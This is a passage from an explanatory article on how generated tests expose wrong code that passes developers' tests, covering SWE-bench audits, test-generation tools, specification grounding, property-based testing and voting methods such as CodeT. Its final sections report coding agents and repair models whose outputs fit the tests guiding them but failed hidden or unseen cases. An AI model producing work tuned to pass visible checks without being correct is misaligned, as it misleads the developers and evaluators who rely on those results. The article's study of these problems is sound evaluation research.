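Each assertion also covers only one input, and its expected result comes from whoever wrote the test. If the test and the contract are based on the same misreading of the task, as could happen with "stutter", Dafny could prove the assertion even though it is wrong.

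## Do generated tests catch wrong code that developers' tests accept?

Four studies published between 2023 and 2026 ran generated tests on code that had already passed tests written by people. All four found wrong code, first in short functions and then in patches for large projects such as Django. The share of patches that failed or behaved differently ranges from under 1% to about 30%, partly because the studies counted different things and people checked only some of the results.

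### Eighty times as many tests for HumanEval

HumanEval, the set of 164 short Python tasks mentioned earlier, had an average of 9.6 tests per task. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average to 764 with a tool called EvalPlus, which works as follows:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and a few existing inputs, then writes about 30 difficult new inputs.
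2. A program changes these inputs according to their type to produce up to 1,000 more.
3. Preconditions, which the researchers wrote by hand for 83 of the tasks, filter out invalid inputs.
4. The reference solution supplies the expected output for each remaining input.

One task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted the list to a set, which removes repeats but does not keep the elements in order. The answers in the original tests were short lists such as [2, 3, 4], which happened to stay in order. A generated test with [6, 8, 1] as both lists exposed the mistake.

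GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. It wrote one program per task, so the new tests rejected 20 of the 145 programs that had passed the old ones. The new tests also changed the ranking of some models. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, scored slightly below ChatGPT on the old tests (71.3% vs. 73.2%) but above it with the new ones (67.1% vs. 63.4%). All of these models are now obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest.

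The reference solutions had faults too. Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164, compared the new versions with the old, and found 18 defects. Ten of the old solutions had wrong logic, five failed on an edge case such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of the faulty solutions was meant to check whether a date is valid. In the four months with 30 days, it should have rejected any day below 1 or above 30. But its author joined the month check to `day < 1 or day > 30` with "and", and left out the brackets around the day check. Python evaluates "and" before "or", so the function applied the upper limit of 30 to every month and rejected 31 December 1999. No original test included a valid date on the 31st. If EvalPlus had used this solution as its reference, its new tests would have rejected programs that handled these dates correctly.

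It would be natural to credit the improvement to the sheer number of tests, but most of it came from a few. Liu and colleagues also built much smaller suites, which kept the original tests and added only generated tests that served a particular purpose:

| Tests | Average per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| With tests chosen for branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
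| With tests chosen to detect mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| With tests chosen to detect other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| With all three kinds | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| All generated tests | 764 | 76.2% |

About four extra tests per task, chosen because they had caught other models' mistakes, account for most of the fall. ChatGPT's scores follow the same pattern. As with the Codeforces hacks, real mistakes were the best guide to useful tests, but the researchers needed the large suite before they could find those few tests.

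### UTBoost and the 36 tasks

Patches for real projects are harder to test than short functions because a test may need a database, particular settings or code from several other files. The full SWE-bench benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Researchers often use one of two subsets, Verified (the 500 tasks described earlier) or Lite (300 tasks).

To select the tasks for Verified, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems. It removed tasks whose descriptions were vague or whose tests could reject correct patches. This filtering did little about tests that accept wrong patches.

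Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, looked for tasks with that second problem. Their tool uses GPT-4o to choose where in the project to add a new test and to write it. It then runs the test on the developer's reference patch and on agents' patches that have already passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the tests and patches and decided together whether the original tests were inadequate.

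In one task, a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a charting library, had to handle missing values in x and y. The developer's test had values missing from both. An agent's patch dropped missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two had different lengths. The patch passed the developer's test but failed a generated test in which only x had a missing value.

UTBoost found 36 tasks with inadequate tests, 13 of which belong to both subsets:

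| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the subset | 300 | 500 |
| Tasks with inadequate tests | 23 | 26 |
| Passing patches for those tasks | 599 | 584 |
| Wrong patches among them | 170 (28%) | 92 (16%) |

The 16% figure covers only the 584 passing patches for the 26 tasks where UTBoost had already found a problem. It leaves out the passing patches for the other 474 tasks in Verified, so it isn't the share of all passing patches that were wrong. A later experiment gives a better idea of the overall rate. *SWE-ABS*, discussed below, reports the results of running UTBoost's tests on all 11,041 patches from 30 newer agents where the patch had passed the original Verified tests. The tests rejected 105, or just under 1%. The newer agents may have made fewer of these mistakes, and the tests can't detect wrong patches on tasks where UTBoost found nothing.

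Yu and colleagues also found errors caused by the way SWE-bench reads test results, rather than by weak tests. SWE-bench uses a small program to read the results from a text log. For Django, this program could misread a test whose name and result were on different lines, and record part of a comment as the test's name. Fixing the program changed the verdict from pass to fail for 64 patches in Lite and 79 in Verified. In these cases, the developer's test may have worked, but the benchmark failed to record the result.

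The paper's headline figure of 345 wrong patches covers both problems. It is the sum of 176 patches in Lite and 169 in Verified, counting patches with both problems once. The 170 and 92 are the better figures for what generated tests found.

### PatchDiff and the patches that behaved differently

SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, although a patch can break behaviour that developers' tests in other files check. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of each project's tests on 877 passing patches by three agents. Excluding tests of coding style, 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passed.

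One of the 68 patches changed how Django encodes session data in an older format. It passed the benchmark's selected tests but failed an existing test of the function that decodes the data. Running the existing tests would have caught the faulty patch without any generated tests.

To look for faults that all of these tests missed, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which searches for a test that tells an agent's patch from the reference:

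1. Run the developers' tests and record which functions they call on the way to the changed code.
2. Show a language model both patches and the related code, and ask for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
3. Run each new test 20 times with each patch. Keep it only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff flagged 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), including 215 that had passed all the developers' tests. It missed 23 of the 68 patches those tests had rejected, so each kind of test caught wrong patches that the other did not.

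The researchers also tried Pynguin, the search-based tool described earlier, on 133 of the patches. It found no differences, but it produced tests for only three of them, apparently because of a bug. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a search-based tool that worked reliably on these projects could find such faults.

A flag from PatchDiff shows that two patches behave differently, but the difference may not matter. One researcher therefore examined 77 of the 260 flagged patches, and discussed doubtful cases with a second:

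| Judgment | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 |
| Right | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

One example of a wrong patch comes from SymPy, an algebra library. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point raised an error about imaginary coordinates even when the coordinates were real numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the false error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. A generated test exposed the mistake by creating such a point, which should have raised an error but didn't.

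The generated tests raised false alarms on the four correct patches. In two cases, the reference patch included a change unrelated to the task. In the other two, the generated test used an input that the program did not have to handle.

In a typical uncertain case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when users tried to save a figure in Python's pickle format. Both the agent's patch and the reference patch stopped the crash. When the figure was loaded again, the reference patch kept the "canvas" on which it is drawn available, while the agent's patch left the canvas empty. The task description did not specify whether the canvas had to remain available, so Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the agent's version was acceptable.

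Of the 22 wrong patches in the sample, 11 had already failed when the researchers ran all the developers' tests. Only the other 11 are confirmed examples of wrong code that passed all those tests. If the sample is typical, about 37 of the 260 patches are like this, or 4% of the original 877. Running every existing test caught 68 wrong patches, so it found more confirmed faults than the generated tests did, with less effort.

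Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. They applied the sample's rate of wrong patches, 22 out of 77, to all 260 flagged patches, which gives about 74 wrong patches, and added the 23 that PatchDiff had not flagged. This estimate counts none of the uncertain patches as wrong. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. The task descriptions are too vague to determine the true figure.

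### SWE-ABS and tests aimed at plausible mistakes

*SWE-ABS*, the source of the Django password example, tested many more patches than UTBoost and rejected a much larger share of them. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the task description, the developer's reference patch and the original tests. The model strengthened the tests in two stages.

In the first stage, the model writes new tests and checks them for unnecessary dependence on the reference patch. A separate tool finds the code that the patch could affect within the same function or class, and the model writes tests for any of those lines that no test has run yet.

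In the second stage, the model writes up to two mutants per task, each a complete patch meant to pass the original tests but still be wrong. A majority vote of three language-model judgments determines whether a mutant is relevant to the task and whether it behaves like the reference. If a wrong mutant passes the current tests, the model writes a test to reject it.

In a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, the program reads data files in which "NO" marks a missing value. It should accept the word in any mix of upper and lower case. A mutant that accepted only "NO" and "no" passed the developer's tests, which used only those two spellings. A test with "No" would expose the mutant. A coverage report would not reveal the gap, because the existing tests already run that line.

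#### Safeguards against copying the reference

Because the model sees the reference patch, its tests may check for details that a correct patch doesn't need to share. As a first safeguard, the model reviews its own tests. In another Astropy task, a generated test required the exact wording of an error message. The revised test looked for a few words, such as "expected" and "found", and the names of the relevant columns. A patch that described the same problem as a "missing" column could still fail.

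The mutants provide a second safeguard. If a mutant fails a test but the judges decide that it behaves like the reference, the model loosens the test.

Even so, when the researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks, they found that 53 tasks had tests tied to the reference. They rewrote or removed those checks before calculating the main results.

They call 53 out of 500 (10.6%) a false-negative rate. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, a review of how researchers evaluate patches, that this label is misleading. The figure is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, whereas a false-negative rate would be the share of correct patches that the tests rejected, which nobody measured.

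#### A fifth of the passing patches

The final tests rejected at least one passing patch on 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%), and 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. All 30 agents changed rank, and their scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points.

A more cautious calculation leaves out the 53 tasks whose tests needed correction. The tests for the remaining tasks rejected 1,683 patches, about 15% of the original 11,041. The excluded tasks contributed the other 501 rejections, but the overall result does not depend on them.

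UTBoost's tests had affected only 10 of the same 500 tasks with the same patches. The attack stage explains only part of the difference, because GPT-5's first set of tests already affected 190 tasks. Two other changes probably mattered more. GPT-5 was stronger than GPT-4o, and it could read the reference patch, which often contains requirements that the task description omits. The result does not depend on GPT-5. On a sample of 50 tasks, tests from the open model GLM-4.7 affected 31, the same number as GPT-5's.

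Access to the reference also makes the rejections harder to interpret. A test of an unstated requirement, as in the password example, may reveal a serious omission or check for something no agent could have known about.

#### What the human labels support

People checked three parts of *SWE-ABS*, but none of these checks shows how many of the 2,184 rejections were right.

The researchers inspected the design of the tests for all 500 tasks and removed the faults they noticed, which makes the rejections more credible. However, they did not judge each rejected patch individually.

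In the second check, people labelled 100 mutants as equivalent to the reference or not, and agreed with the language-model judges on 98. This supports relying on the judges in the second stage. However, the mutants came from a model asked to make a specific mistake and explain it, so they may be easier to judge than patches by agents trying to solve the task.

The third check is the only one that looked at rejected patches. Two of the researchers sorted 100 of them by the cause of the failure:

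| Cause | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 47 |
| Incomplete fix | 35 |
| Wrong type of value | 7 |
| Boundary case | 6 |
| Off by one | 1 |
| Other | 4 |

Some of the patches are plainly wrong. Sphinx, a documentation tool, has to print the Python expression `A[()]`, and one agent's patch printed `A[]`, which is not valid Python. But the researchers sorted patches only by type of error, with no category for patches that were correct or too unclear to judge. Wang and colleagues put 55 of their 77 patches in those two categories. Without them, the sample of 100 doesn't show how often the strengthened tests gave the wrong result.

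### How do the studies compare?

The clearest way to compare the studies is to ask what each percentage is a share of and what a person confirmed:

| Study | What it counted | Source of the verdict | Human confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus | 20 of GPT-4's 145 passing programs | Rewritten reference solution | No count for individual programs |
| UTBoost, on Verified | 92 of 584 passing patches, from 26 selected tasks | Comparison with the reference patch | Two researchers reviewed differences between patches; no separate count of confirmed rejections |
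| PatchDiff, all developers' tests | 68 of 877 passing patches | Existing tests that the reference passes | No separate count |
| PatchDiff, generated tests | 260 of 877 passing patches | Comparison with the reference patch | In a sample of 77: 22 wrong, 4 right, 51 uncertain |
| SWE-ABS | 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches | New tests that the reference passes | Causes assigned to 100 rejections, with no option for "right" or "uncertain" |

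The 19.8% from *SWE-ABS* and the 29.6% from PatchDiff measure different things. PatchDiff looked for any difference from the reference, while *SWE-ABS* tried to remove tests of differences that did not matter. The agents and patches also differed. A better comparison for the 19.8% is the estimate of 11% to 31% derived from PatchDiff's manual sample. The 19.8% falls within that range, but the range is too wide to offer much support.

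Every result in the table depends on a reference solution, and the generated tests may contain the same mistakes as that reference. EvalPlus reduced this risk by rewriting the references. Doing the same would take far more work for patches to projects such as Django, where a reference can be long and depend on code that took years to develop.

Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers judging each patch. All five agreed on only 118 patches (62%). The developers did not work on the projects, and some requirements may never have been written down.

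Generated tests can also expose mistakes in human labels. In another experiment that Wu and colleagues review, researchers ran generated tests on 638 patches for Java programs that people had already labelled right or wrong. The tests flagged 16 of the 257 patches labelled right. The researchers rechecked these and found that ten were mislabelled and six were false alarms. The tests also flagged 274 of the 381 patches labelled wrong, but missed the rest, more than a quarter.

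The large SWE-bench studies lack this follow-up. Ten of the 16 objections were justified, but that proportion comes from a small number of Java patches and is not a reliable guide to the 2,184 rejections in *SWE-ABS*. The firmest conclusion for SWE-bench is that generated tests exposed definite mistakes in individual cases, including some that all the developers' tests missed. It is uncertain how many of the other rejected patches were wrong.

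### Newer audits and the standing of the benchmarks

In February 2026, after these studies began, OpenAI announced that it would stop using SWE-bench Verified, which it had created, partly because some tests rejected correct patches and models might have seen the solutions during training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark with tasks in several programming languages.

Harder tasks do not necessarily come with better tests. When Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the new tests rejected at least one passing patch on 97 of them (65%). The figure for Verified was 50%, but the comparison is unfair to Pro because the researchers chose only Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed. The 500 Verified tasks had no such restriction, and the new tests can't reject a passing patch on a task that has none. Average scores on Pro fell by 16.5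 percentage points, close to the 14.6 for Verified.

In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken.

Researchers have continued to find weak tests in Verified. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a task that requires changing Django's `escape` function, which makes text safe to display on a web page. The `urlize` function, which turns web addresses into links, needs a matching change. A patch that omits this second change passes every developer test, because those tests check only the output of `escape`.

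*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail that includes audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on a cleaned set of tasks. A similar record for a study such as *SWE-ABS* could show which rejections a person had confirmed and which were still in doubt.

Some newer benchmarks use generated tests from the start. In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, an agent follows experts' instructions to write tests that adapt to each submitted solution. This should make it easier to accept solutions that differ from the developer's. However, two solutions to the same task may be given different tests, so a difference in their results could come from the tests as well as the code.

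In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but whose code it can't read. The 200 tasks range from small utilities to FFmpeg. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, another agent wrote the tests after studying the original program, its code and its existing tests. Each test has to pass on the original and fail on a dummy program. The reference is less of a problem here than in SWE-bench because the task is to reproduce what the original program does, so even its buggy output counts as correct.

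## Can language models write independent tests without a reference answer?

The generated tests for SWE-bench relied on a reference patch, and those for HEx on a reference contract. A developer writing new software has neither. A language model can produce thousands of inputs for the new program, but the expected results must come from another source, and every such source can introduce mistakes into the tests.

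| Source of the expected result | Mistake it can pass on |
|---|---|
| The code's present behaviour | Any fault already in the code |
| The written description | Omissions, ambiguous wording and the model's misreadings |
| A general property, such as "decoding an encoded text returns the original" | A property that the program was never meant to have |
| Agreement among several generated programs and tests | A misreading that most of them share |

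### What a shared mistake costs

Suppose that 20% of a model's programs are wrong and that its tests miss 30% of the wrong ones, regardless of how the mistakes arose. Then 6% of all programs are wrong but pass the tests (0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06). If the tests share the misreadings behind the wrong programs, they might miss 80% of those programs instead, and 16% of all programs would be wrong but pass (0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16).

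The developer sees only the accepted programs. If neither suite rejects a correct program, the independent tests accept 86% of all programs, and about 7% of those are wrong (6 out of 86). The tests that share the misreading accept 96%, and about 17% of those are wrong (16 out of 96). With no tests, 20% would be wrong, so the tests that share the misreading are hardly worth running, however many there are.

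The miss rate in this calculation depends on the mistakes the program's author actually makes. A test suite could detect nearly every mutant and still miss most errors caused by misreading the task, because mutants are made through small edits to the code rather than through misunderstanding.

### Tests that have to pass on the current code

A tool that records a program's outputs as the expected results copies its faults, as described earlier. A language model can write the expected results itself, but some tools then undo this advantage by keeping only the tests that pass. Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, studied two such tools. One of them, CoverAgent, works like this:

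1. Ask a language model for several tests.
2. Discard any test that does not run or that fails on the current code.
3. Keep the others only if they increase coverage.
4. Repeat, and tell the model to avoid tests like those that failed.

Step 2 assumes the code is right. If the code is wrong, a test that exposes the fault will fail, and the tool will discard it. Step 4 then steers the model away from the faulty code. The other tool, CoverUp, prompts the model to repair failing tests, which can turn a correct expected result into a wrong one.

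Mathews and Nagappan ran both tools, along with GitHub Copilot, on 287 faulty programs by students in an introductory Python course. Copilot has no such filter because it does not run its tests. The researchers then ran each finished test suite on a correct solution to the same exercise. A suite that passes on the faulty program and fails on the correct one contains at least one test that requires the faulty behavior.

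| Tool | Suites produced | Suites that endorsed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 287 | 12 (4%) |
| CoverAgent | 287 | 171 (60%) |
| CoverUp | 91 | 62 (68%) |

Copilot's figure slightly understates how many of its suites contain a test that requires the faulty behavior, because it excludes suites that also contain a test exposing the fault, which fail on both programs. But 194 of Copilot's suites (68%) failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one, as a tester would want. CoverAgent discarded 470 tests of this kind during generation, and CoverUp discarded 400.

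Removing the filter doesn't solve the whole problem. In one example, the function `find_sum` returned a + b + 1, and Copilot wrote tests that expected 1 and 2 to give 4, and 100 and 200 to give 301. The function had no description, so the model had only its name and the faulty code to work from.

The same thing can happen in established projects. For more than three years, SymPy had the wrong Morse code for the digit 1. When Mathews and Nagappan ran CoverAgent and CoverUp on that version, both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

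These experiments used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A stronger model would write more tests that expose faults, but a tool with this filter would discard those too. The filter makes sense only for regression testing, where the developer trusts the current code and wants to notice later changes.

### Tests written from the description

When a model writes tests from a written description without having seen the code, the tests can't inherit the code's faults. In many projects, though, a developer asks a model for a program and then for tests in the same conversation. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this order harms the tests.

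Five models wrote ten programs for each task in three sets of Python problems. The study discarded correct programs and any that failed more than half of the reference tests, then, for each task, chose the remaining program that failed the fewest. The model that wrote the chosen program then wrote tests, either in the same conversation or in a new one that contained only the task description. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution.

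Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the code. All five models did worse when they wrote tests after the code. Pasting the code into a new conversation also reduced detection, and once the model had the code, adding the description hardly helped.

Neither the number of tests nor differences in line coverage explained the gap. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had the code and checked its own tests with a series of questions, it wrote 7,789 tests, but these detected fewer faults than the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone. Asking the models to reason step by step did not close the gap.

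Suites written from the description were often less likely than the others to include an input that made the faulty program go wrong, yet they detected more faults. The most likely explanation is that the models that had seen the code chose suitable inputs but wrote down the wrong expected results. Konstantinou and colleagues also think so, although they did not check the expected results directly.

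The researchers deliberately chose faults that are hard to find, so neither 25% nor 14% is a typical detection rate. But the same model wrote the tests in both conditions, so the difference between the rates measures how much seeing the code reduced detection. It does not measure the effect of misreadings that the model would repeat in a new conversation, which may account for many of the faults that both sets of tests missed.

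#### When the tester knows more than the programmer

A description may also leave requirements out. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, wrote short requests for small Python functions that omitted some of the rules. One function, `clamp`, forces a number into the range from `lo` to `hi`. It must also reject a range where `lo` is greater than `hi`, which is easy to forget.

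Two Claude models wrote 48 programs for eight such tasks, and 30 of the programs were faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests for all of them without seeing the code. The researchers varied what they told it:

| What the tester received | Faulty programs caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 |
| The request, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The request, and an instruction to list the behaviours first | 2 |
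| The request, and an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The request, and all the rules in one paragraph | 27 |
| The request, and the rules as a checklist with one test per rule | 30 |

Extra tests and better planning helped little when the tester didn't have the rules. Given the rules in just a plain paragraph, it missed a fault only three times. All three misses were on a task about splitting money, where it had the relevant rule but did not write a test that triggered the fault.

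The rules also reduced false alarms. On three other tasks with trickier behaviour, 33% of the checks with the edge-case instruction wrongly rejected correct code, compared with 0% for the checklist. One of these tasks was to convert positive numbers to Excel column names. Three separate suites written with the edge-case instruction expected an error for 0, although the rules covered only positive numbers and the reference program returned an empty string. The 30 out of 30 and the 0% come from different tasks, so the study does not show one set of suites achieving both.

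The checklist is close to an answer key, which makes these results less surprising. Haeri and Ghelichi wrote both the checklist's rules and the hidden tests used to identify faulty programs, and the models that wrote the programs never saw the rules. The experiment therefore shows that a tester who knows the requirements can find the ones a programmer missed, but not that a model can work out the requirements by itself. When a model derived its own rules from the request, the tests provided only part of the benefit, because the rules mostly repeated the request.

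The researchers added six tasks based on published standards, such as the check digit in ISBN-10 book numbers, to address the worry that they had picked edge cases to suit their method. On these tasks, the checklist caught all the faulty programs and the edge-case instruction caught 32%. People had still written the rules, in this case a standards committee.

Mistakes in the rules carry over to the tests. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs, the number of faulty programs the tests caught fell from 30 to 6. When they kept the correct rules but added a wrong one, under which the fault counted as correct behavior, the tests still caught all 30 faulty programs, but 15 of the 87 tests had a wrong expected result. The rules made no difference on eight algorithmic tasks with complete descriptions, because the 45 programs the models wrote had no mistakes for the tests to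 catch.

### Properties that hold without an answer

Property-based tests also need no reference answer. For every x, sin(π - x) equals sin(x), so a sine function that returns different values for these two inputs is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which value is correct. Testers call such a relation between outputs metamorphic. Because the relation comes from mathematics, it can't contain the programmer's mistake.

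Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an AI agent look for such properties in 100 popular Python packages. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, followed this procedure for each module:

1. Read the code, its documentation and the places that call it.
2. Propose properties that the code claims to have.
3. Write tests of those properties with Hypothesis, the property-based testing tool described earlier, and run them.
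4. If a test fails, decide whether the test or the code is wrong. Then either revise the test or write a bug report.

One bug was in a function from a toolkit for Amazon's cloud services. The function was meant to split a dictionary (a table of names and values) into chunks, so joining the chunks should restore the original. Instead, it returned the first chunk over and over, and the test exposed this without anyone listing the correct chunks. In NumPy, the most widely used numerical library for Python, rounding errors sometimes made a function return negative random numbers from a distribution that has no negative values. The maintainers of both projects accepted a fix.

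The agent produced 984 bug reports. A model scored them all, and two of the researchers examined a random 50 from the top 80%. They judged 56% of these to be real bugs and 32% to be worth reporting to the maintainers. The share of real bugs is probably lower across all 984 reports, since the sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth. The 56% is also imprecise, because a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points and the two researchers often disagreed until they had discussed a case. With a stricter scoring method, 18 of the 21 top reports were real bugs. The agent cost $5.56 per report, or roughly $10 per real bug.

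Some false alarms arose because the agent misjudged what the developers wanted. The requests library has a class, `LookupDict`, that is built on Python's dictionary type. The agent reported that it did not behave like a dictionary, but a maintainer had explained years earlier that it was not supposed to. In another library, the agent found that a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended and followed from the older Julian calendar, though they agreed it was confusing.

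In an experiment by Haeri and Ghelichi, property-based tests written from the short request caught 28 of the 30 faulty programs. But two of the 15 sets of tests also rejected the reference solution, because the model had added a requirement that a program for reading Roman numerals refuse "IIII", when the rules prohibited only invalid characters.

A property can also be too weak to reveal a fault, like the `findMax` postcondition that checks only that the result is in the list. Maaz and colleagues counted how many of the agent's bug reports were right but not how many bugs it missed, so their study doesn't show how often this happened.

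### Agreement among programs and tests

A language model can write a hundred programs for the same task, and a tool can then look for the answer that most of them give. N-version programming, which dates from 1978, uses the same idea. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions return.

The benefit depends on whether the programs fail independently. Suppose three programs each fail on 1% of inputs. If their failures are independent, at least two fail together on about 0.03% of inputs. If half of each program's failures fall on the same difficult inputs, the majority can be wrong on about 0.5% of inputs, roughly 17 times as often.

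Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They used 27 programs that people at two universities had written separately from the same specification. Each program was very reliable by itself, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that several programs failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

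Voting can still help, but the experiment shows that programs written by different authors can share mistakes. This is probably a bigger problem for a hundred programs from one language model, which share an author as well as a specification. The problem is relevant again because, as *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce.

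#### CodeT

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, extended the vote to tests. The method chooses one program from many as follows:

1. Ask a language model for many programs and, separately, for many tests, each with an input and an expected output.
2. Run every program on every test.
3. Group the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
4. Score each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass.
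5. Return any program from the group with the highest score.

Suppose programs A and B pass the same three tests, while program C passes four. CodeT multiplies the number of programs in a group by the number of tests they pass, so the group with A and B scores 2 × 3 = 6 and C scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT therefore returns A or B. It doesn't choose by the number of tests passed alone, because some of the tests may be wrong.

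CodeT assumes that the model produces programs and tests independently, and that two wrong programs rarely agree. It works well when these assumptions hold. With an OpenAI model from 2022, it raised the share of HumanEval problems solved with a single program from 47.0% to 65.8%. That model is obsolete, but researchers still use CodeT as a baseline, for example in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026).

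When several programs share a misreading, the vote can select a wrong program. One HumanEval problem asks for a list in ascending or descending order, depending on whether the sum of its first and last values is odd or even. The problem description gives this sum as "sum( first index value, last index value)". Three programs added the two values, as intended, and passed 158 tests, for a score of 474. Four programs added up the whole list and passed 138 tests, for a score of 552, so CodeT chose one of the four.

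On 53 of 164 problems, one of the weaker models wrote a correct program but CodeT ranked a different group of programs first. Chen and colleagues attribute about 80% of these cases to the model misunderstanding the problem description, and the rest to ambiguous wording, missing edge cases and missing import statements.

#### ConVerTest

CodeT uses unreliable tests to choose a program. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, also use the chosen program to remove unreliable tests. Their tool, ConVerTest, works from the description alone:

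1. Ask the model for a varied set of test outlines, each with an input but no expected result.
2. Have the model complete each outline several times. Group the completions that make the same check, and keep the most common one.
3. Separately, have the model write a program, ask questions about possible mistakes in it, answer them, and revise the program if necessary. Repeat this to get several programs.
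4. Run every program on every test, and group the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
5. Score each group by multiplying the number of tests passed by the square root of the number of programs, and select a program from the top group.
6. Keep the tests that the selected program passes, and discard the others.

The square root in step 5 gives less weight to the size of a group than CodeT does, so that many copies of a mediocre program are less likely to win. To measure the results, the researchers used reference solutions that the tool never saw. A test counted as valid if the reference solution passed it. These are the shares of valid tests on BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult Python tasks:

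| Model | Tests written in one step | After the vote in step 2 | After the filter in step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 62% | 76% | 91% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 61% | 72% | 86% |
| Gemma 3.3 | 35% | 51% | 90% |

On a second set of problems, the final shares were 84% to 88%. The improvement is large, especially for the weakest model, but 9% to 16% of the remaining tests still had a mistake.

The filter also removed between 4% and 11% of the valid tests. Even a small loss matters because, unless their results were unstable, these tests would have exposed faults in the selected program. The reference solution passes every valid test, and ConVerTest discards a test only if the selected program fails it, so the two programs must behave differently. CoverAgent's filter has the same flaw, but the flaw does less damage in ConVerTest because of how ConVerTest chooses the program.

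Taherkhani and colleagues also examined why 100 tests were invalid. In 28, the model had added a requirement that was not in the description. It had misunderstood the task in 15 and misread an edge case in 12. In another 12, the description was ambiguous or incomplete. Voting can remove an invented requirement if it appears in one sample out of ten, but not if it appears in most of them.

One response is to vary how the model reaches its answer. *DuET* (2026) predicts a test's expected output in two ways, by running generated code and by having a language model work through pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), and combines the results by vote. The same coding error is unlikely to affect both predictions, but both start from the same description, so a misreading of it can make both wrong.

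### Hidden tests and separate authors

A test can lose its independence through use. If a programmer changes the code until a failing test passes, the pass is partly a result of fitting the code to that test. A held-out test avoids this problem.

In 2015, Smith and colleagues studied programs that repair faulty code automatically. According to Wu and colleagues, the study used one set of tests to guide the repairs and another, developed independently, to judge them. Stronger guiding tests were associated with better results on the independent tests, but some repairs fitted only the tests that had guided them. Patches by novice programmers had the same problem.

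Wu and colleagues also review a newer experiment in which language models repaired code in 449 tasks and checked their patches with generated tests. The patches that passed were then evaluated with a hidden set of tests.

| Model and stage | Passed the generated tests | Of those, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first patch | 229 | 50 (22%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 64 (25%) |
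| GPT-4o, first patch | 176 | 58 (33%) |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 71 (36%) |

After revision, 22 more patches from each model passed the generated tests, but only eight more from Claude and nine more from GPT-4o also passed the hidden tests. Revision therefore produced more good patches, but the generated tests made the improvement look more than twice as large as it was.

Recent coding agents show a similar gap on larger jobs. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents from written requirements. The coding agents could test their work on a few example cases before the final evaluation on unseen ones. Eleven of the new agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

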